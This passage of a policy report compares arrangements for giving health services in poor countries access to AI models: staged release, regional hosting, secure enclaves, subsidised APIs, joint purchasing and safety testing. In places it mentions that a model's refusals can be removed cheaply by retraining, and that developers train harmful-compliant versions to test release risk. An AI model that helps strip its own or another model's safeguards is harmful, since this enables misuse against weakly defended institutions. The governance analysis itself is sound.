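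These rates are assumptions, and the ranking of policies depends heavily on them. Commey's simulations compared four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted release, and each was best under some assumptions. Poor countries may fare worse under release than the example suggests, because a hospital with no security staff can't use a new model to defend itself, but casual criminals can use it to attack the hospital.

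### Seven arrangements compared

The table shows ratings of seven arrangements against the five tests, for a health service in a place with poor connections. The ratings are rough judgements. "No change" means the result depends on how the service reaches the model.

| Arrangement | Does it exist? | Affordable | Usable with a poor connection | Adaptable | Hard to cut off | Protected against misuse |
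|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models open, large ones by API | Yes | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Release after a delay | Yes | Partial | Partial | Good | Good | Partial |
| Weights licensed to a regional host | Mostly a proposal | Partial | Poor | Good | Partial | Good |
| Protected hardware | Only for smaller models | Poor | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Subsidised API with guaranteed service | Subsidies exist; the guarantee is a proposal | Good | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |
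| Joint purchasing of API access | Proposal | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Safety testing before release | Yes, mostly voluntary | No change | No change | No change | No change | Partial |

### Small models open, large ones by API

Google publishes Gemma but keeps Gemini behind its API, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss but not GPT-6. A clinic can afford to use both kinds of model because it pays no fee per question for the small published one and needs no data centre to use the large one through the API.

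The other ratings are partial because each model lacks the other's strengths. A local team can run the small model offline, retrain it and keep it, but only the large model has a provider watching for misuse.

A fixed definition of "small" would soon go out of date, because models that fit on a phone keep improving. Rules based on training computation have a similar weakness. Gomes notes that the EU's AI law presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Toh and Jain would put more weight on tests of dangerous abilities. But one company's decision to withhold a large model has little effect if another publishes a comparable one, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

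### Release after a delay

Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The American company Thinking Machines did something similar on a smaller scale. It previewed Inkling-Small and planned to publish the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

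Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a longer release process for stronger models. A small group gets API access first, then the public does, with monitoring. The company next offers fine-tuning on its own computers, before any release of the weights. It may stop at any stage, and has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next.

A delay gives defenders a head start only if they finish their repairs before attackers find another model and before the weights come out. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of this is:

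chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish repairs, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the delay in years. If λ is 0.95 per year and the delay is three months, a software company that needs three months on average to finish repairs has a 57% chance of finishing in time, and a hospital network that needs a year on average has a 20% chance. A six-month delay raises these chances to 74% and 32%.

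Hospitals in poor countries would therefore gain little from a short delay unless they got early access and help using it. Early access has tended to go to other organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave a small group of trusted organisations access to a powerful hacking model.

Once the weights are public, users can adapt the model and nobody can withdraw it. Cost and offline use are rated partial because a large model still needs a server or a hosting provider. Protection against misuse is also rated partial because the developer's monitoring ends when people download the weights.

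### Weights licensed to a regional host

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds. A regional version would let an organisation in, say, Nairobi do the same for East Africa. It could work like this:

1. The developer and the host sign a licence covering who may use the model, whether the host may train it further, and what happens if either side withdraws.
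2. The developer sends encrypted weights, which the host keeps on guarded machines.
3. Clinics and companies open accounts with the host, which checks them and filters requests in local languages.
4. The host reports serious misuse to the developer without passing on patients' notes.
5. The developer sends corrections and new versions.

Existing proposals include parts of such an arrangement. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests a public service with computing credits and multilingual models, initially hosted on India's supercomputers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests giving some models only to approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data.

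A regional host could teach the model Acholi from raw text, which a developer's API usually doesn't allow. It could also keep its machines busier than one ministry could, although a global provider would probably still be cheaper. Clinics would still need an internet connection. Protection against misuse would be good until someone stole the weights, which would have the same effect as publishing them.

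The host would be only partly protected against being cut off. A foreign government couldn't directly turn off machines in Nairobi, but it could forbid the developer from sending updates. It might also block the original transfer. China's draft controls, for example, could require permission to put a large model on a foreign customer's servers.

### Protected hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run a program without letting the computer's owner read it. A developer could send encrypted weights to a clinic's machine. The enclave would prove that it was running approved software, receive a key and decrypt the weights inside. The clinic would get answers but could not copy the weights or remove the model's refusals by retraining it.

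The machine could also work offline. Gomes describes licences that the hardware checks by itself and that staff renew when they have a connection or receive a renewal by hand. If the licence runs out, the machine slows down or stops. With a 90-day licence, a clinic cut off by its supplier would have up to three months to find a replacement.

Gomes reports that a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights wrote about 26 tokens a second under Intel's protection, compared with 10 on an ordinary processor. Protection doesn't normally speed up a program, so the two set-ups probably differed in other ways. Still, 26 tokens a second is fast enough for a clinic. Large models need graphics processors, which were 12 times faster on average. But most secure enclaves run on ordinary processors, and data moving between the two types of processor has not been encrypted. The protection therefore works best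 for small models, whose weights developers often publish anyway. Tse and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated these methods with frontier models.

FlexHEG, a proposed design for AI chips, would put the processor in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. It would depend on Nvidia and a few other companies building it, and older chips would stay in use for years. A government could abuse a remote off-switch to punish a rival or silence critics. Gomes suggests requiring several parties to sign before anyone could use the switch.

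Sealing a model inside a secure enclave is expensive because clinics would need special machines instead of cheap phones. Clinics could only partly adapt the model, by changing the prompt but not the weights, although researchers have designed ways to train a small model from a large sealed one. The seal also protects only partly against misuse. It prevents tampering, but a provider can't spot a scammer using a machine that never goes online.

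### Subsidised access with guaranteed service

A subsidy can leave practical questions open. Horizon 1000, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI's health programme, aims to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028. Vota (2026), in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, points out that the two organisations haven't announced where the model will run, who will own any adapted version, or who will pay in 2029.

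The model may be the easiest part to pay for. The budget is $50,000 per clinic over about three years. If each of the 1,000 clinics asked 1,000 short questions a month in English, the total cost at the prices used earlier would be $3,360 a year on GPT-6 Luna or about $269,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about $3 or $269 per clinic. Staff, devices and connections would probably be a bigger problem when the grant ends.

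A useful guarantee could fix the price for several years and require a year's notice before the company retires a model. It could also give the ministry a copy of its data and training examples. Under some software contracts, the supplier also deposits a copy of the product with a third party, which releases it if the supplier fails. An AI developer could deposit model weights in the same way, but would probably refuse for its strongest models.

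A company also can't promise what its government will allow, as Anthropic's June 2026 shutdown showed, so even guaranteed access gets only a partial rating for being hard to cut off. A stronger guarantee would need the government to exempt health services in advance, or the company to pay for a tested replacement. On the other tests, guaranteed access has the same strengths and weaknesses as an ordinary API, except that the subsidy makes it affordable.

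### Buying together

Vota argues that one country has no leverage over a large technology company but that twenty negotiating together would have some. Governments already pool money for vaccines through Gavi, an international alliance. For AI, they could publish one set of requirements, invite bids and let each country order under the same contract.

If twenty governments bought access together and each sent 10 million short English questions a month, their combined bill would be $56,000 a month on Luna and about $4.5 million on Astra. The smaller sum is unlikely to earn a large discount, so affordability gets only a partial rating. They may have more success negotiating where patients' data goes, which languages the provider tests and how much notice it gives.

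A single country can sometimes get better terms too. In December 2025, Kenya signed a $1.6 billion health agreement with the United States that included sharing data. A consumer group sued, and Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing parts while it considered whether they were constitutional.

Joint purchasing would not help clinics without an internet connection. It could also leave twenty countries dependent on one company, so the contract should name at least two suppliers.

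### Safety testing before release

Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, recommend judging an open-weight release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after skilled tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. This assessment places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish green-zone models. Yellow-zone models need a staged release or restricted access, and developers should hold back red-zone models.

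Countries differ in how well they can withstand harm from a model, but published weights reach all of them. Harm that German hospitals could cope with might overwhelm Malawi's. A developer therefore has to decide which countries' defences to consider, and the countries with the weakest defences are unlikely to take part in that decision.

Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models and brought in four outside organisations, whose tests covered subjects such as weapons, hacking and conversations about suicide. It also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, to find out what people could do with the models after removing the refusals. It concluded that publishing the weights would probably add no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

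Such comparisons can miss harm that builds up over many releases. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. By that measure, publishing gpt-oss changed little, partly because other companies had already published similar models.

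Testing gets a partial rating because it can prevent a dangerous release but can't protect anyone if a dangerous model is released by mistake. If a model fails the tests, neither clinics nor criminals get its weights. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

### A health ministry with two models

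A ministry can combine several of these arrangements now. Suppose it gives 500 health workers phones that can run a small model, and they ask 100,000 questions a month, of which 20,000 are hard. Each question could go through these steps:

1. The app checks for danger signs such as convulsions or heavy bleeding. If it finds one, it immediately shows the national emergency guideline, without waiting for either model.
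2. If the question is on a list of routine topics that the ministry has tested, the small model answers on the phone.
3. The app sends any other question to a server run by the ministry, which removes names and forwards the question to a large model's API.
4. Without a connection, the app saves the question, shows the relevant guideline and gives the number of a doctor on duty. It does not pass the hard question to the small model.

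The sorting step needs as much attention as the models. Suppose the app recognises 90% of hard questions and wrongly sends 5% of routine ones to the API. The API then receives 22,000 questions a month, which would cost $493 on Astra. With the $1,611 a month assumed earlier for the phones, the total is $2,104. Sending everything to Astra would cost $2,240, only $136 more, so the main benefit to the ministry is a service that keeps working offline.

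If the connection fails 2% of the time, about 360 hard questions a month have to wait. But the small model answers 2,000 hard questions that the app mistook for routine ones, and the health workers may never know about the error. The ministry should have clinicians review a random sample of the small model's answers, and remove a topic from the routine list when they find mistakes in it.

If the supplier failed and its API closed, the ministry would need another way to answer 22,000 questions a month, or about 730 a day. At five minutes each, answering them by phone would take 61 hours a day, which is full-time work for eight doctors. The ministry therefore needs a second supplier from the start, preferably in another country. It should test both suppliers' models on the same few hundred difficult cases in each language.

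Because every API request passes through the ministry's server, staff can switch suppliers there without updating 500 phones. They could practise switching by turning off the main supplier for a day every few months. The server is also a weak point, so the ministry needs a spare and a backup connection. If both suppliers failed, the phones would still answer routine questions, and the duty doctors would have to take the most urgent of the other questions.

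The small model is harder to correct. If someone found a dangerous error, the ministry would have to get a corrected file to every phone, and some phones might not connect for weeks. The app could show the date of its last update and stop answering questions on any topic the ministry has withdrawn.

### Who would pay

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to spread AI's gains across borders. Rich countries and companies could share computing power and skills, access to models, or money. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) add the condition that sharing should not spread dangerous capabilities. API access meets this condition more easily than weights do, so donors have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to prefer it.

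| Who pays | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of rich countries | Aid, or loans for buying their companies' AI | Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023 |
| AI companies, through prices | Lower prices in poorer countries | People elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount |
| AI companies, through profits | A promise to donate part of any enormous future profit | Companies have duties to their shareholders |
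| A global fund | Contributions from governments, companies and charities, as with Gavi | Somebody has to persuade them to contribute |
| A public body that owns shares in AI companies | It pays out the dividends internationally | It needs money to buy the shares |

Lower prices would help individuals most. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month costs at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. They found no leading developer that varied its subscription price by country in early 2025. OpenAI later introduced a cheaper plan, Go, in India, though it offers less than the $20 plan.

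Loans are also available, but on a small scale. The US export bank approved nearly $8 million of financing for foreign buyers of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Such loans help American companies compete with Chinese ones, so the US government has its own reason to offer them. They are also tied to American products, which a clinic might not otherwise have chosen.

The Windfall Clause, a promise to donate future profits, would cost a company nothing until it became extraordinarily rich. That makes it easier to sign, but it wouldn't help a clinic that needs a phone this year. By early 2025, OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop a similar limit on its investors' returns.

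Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk spending, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI tools for health or education. The costs above support this recommendation, since a donor that pays only for tokens covers one of the smallest. Money for phones, electricity, local-language testing and staff would help a clinic whichever model it used.

Donors can also use subsidised access to put pressure on the countries that receive it. A government that pays for a poor country's API access could demand that country's vote at the UN or access to its minerals, and stop paying if the country refuses. The donor could do the same with grants for computers and staff, but it couldn't take back a model that clinics had already downloaded.
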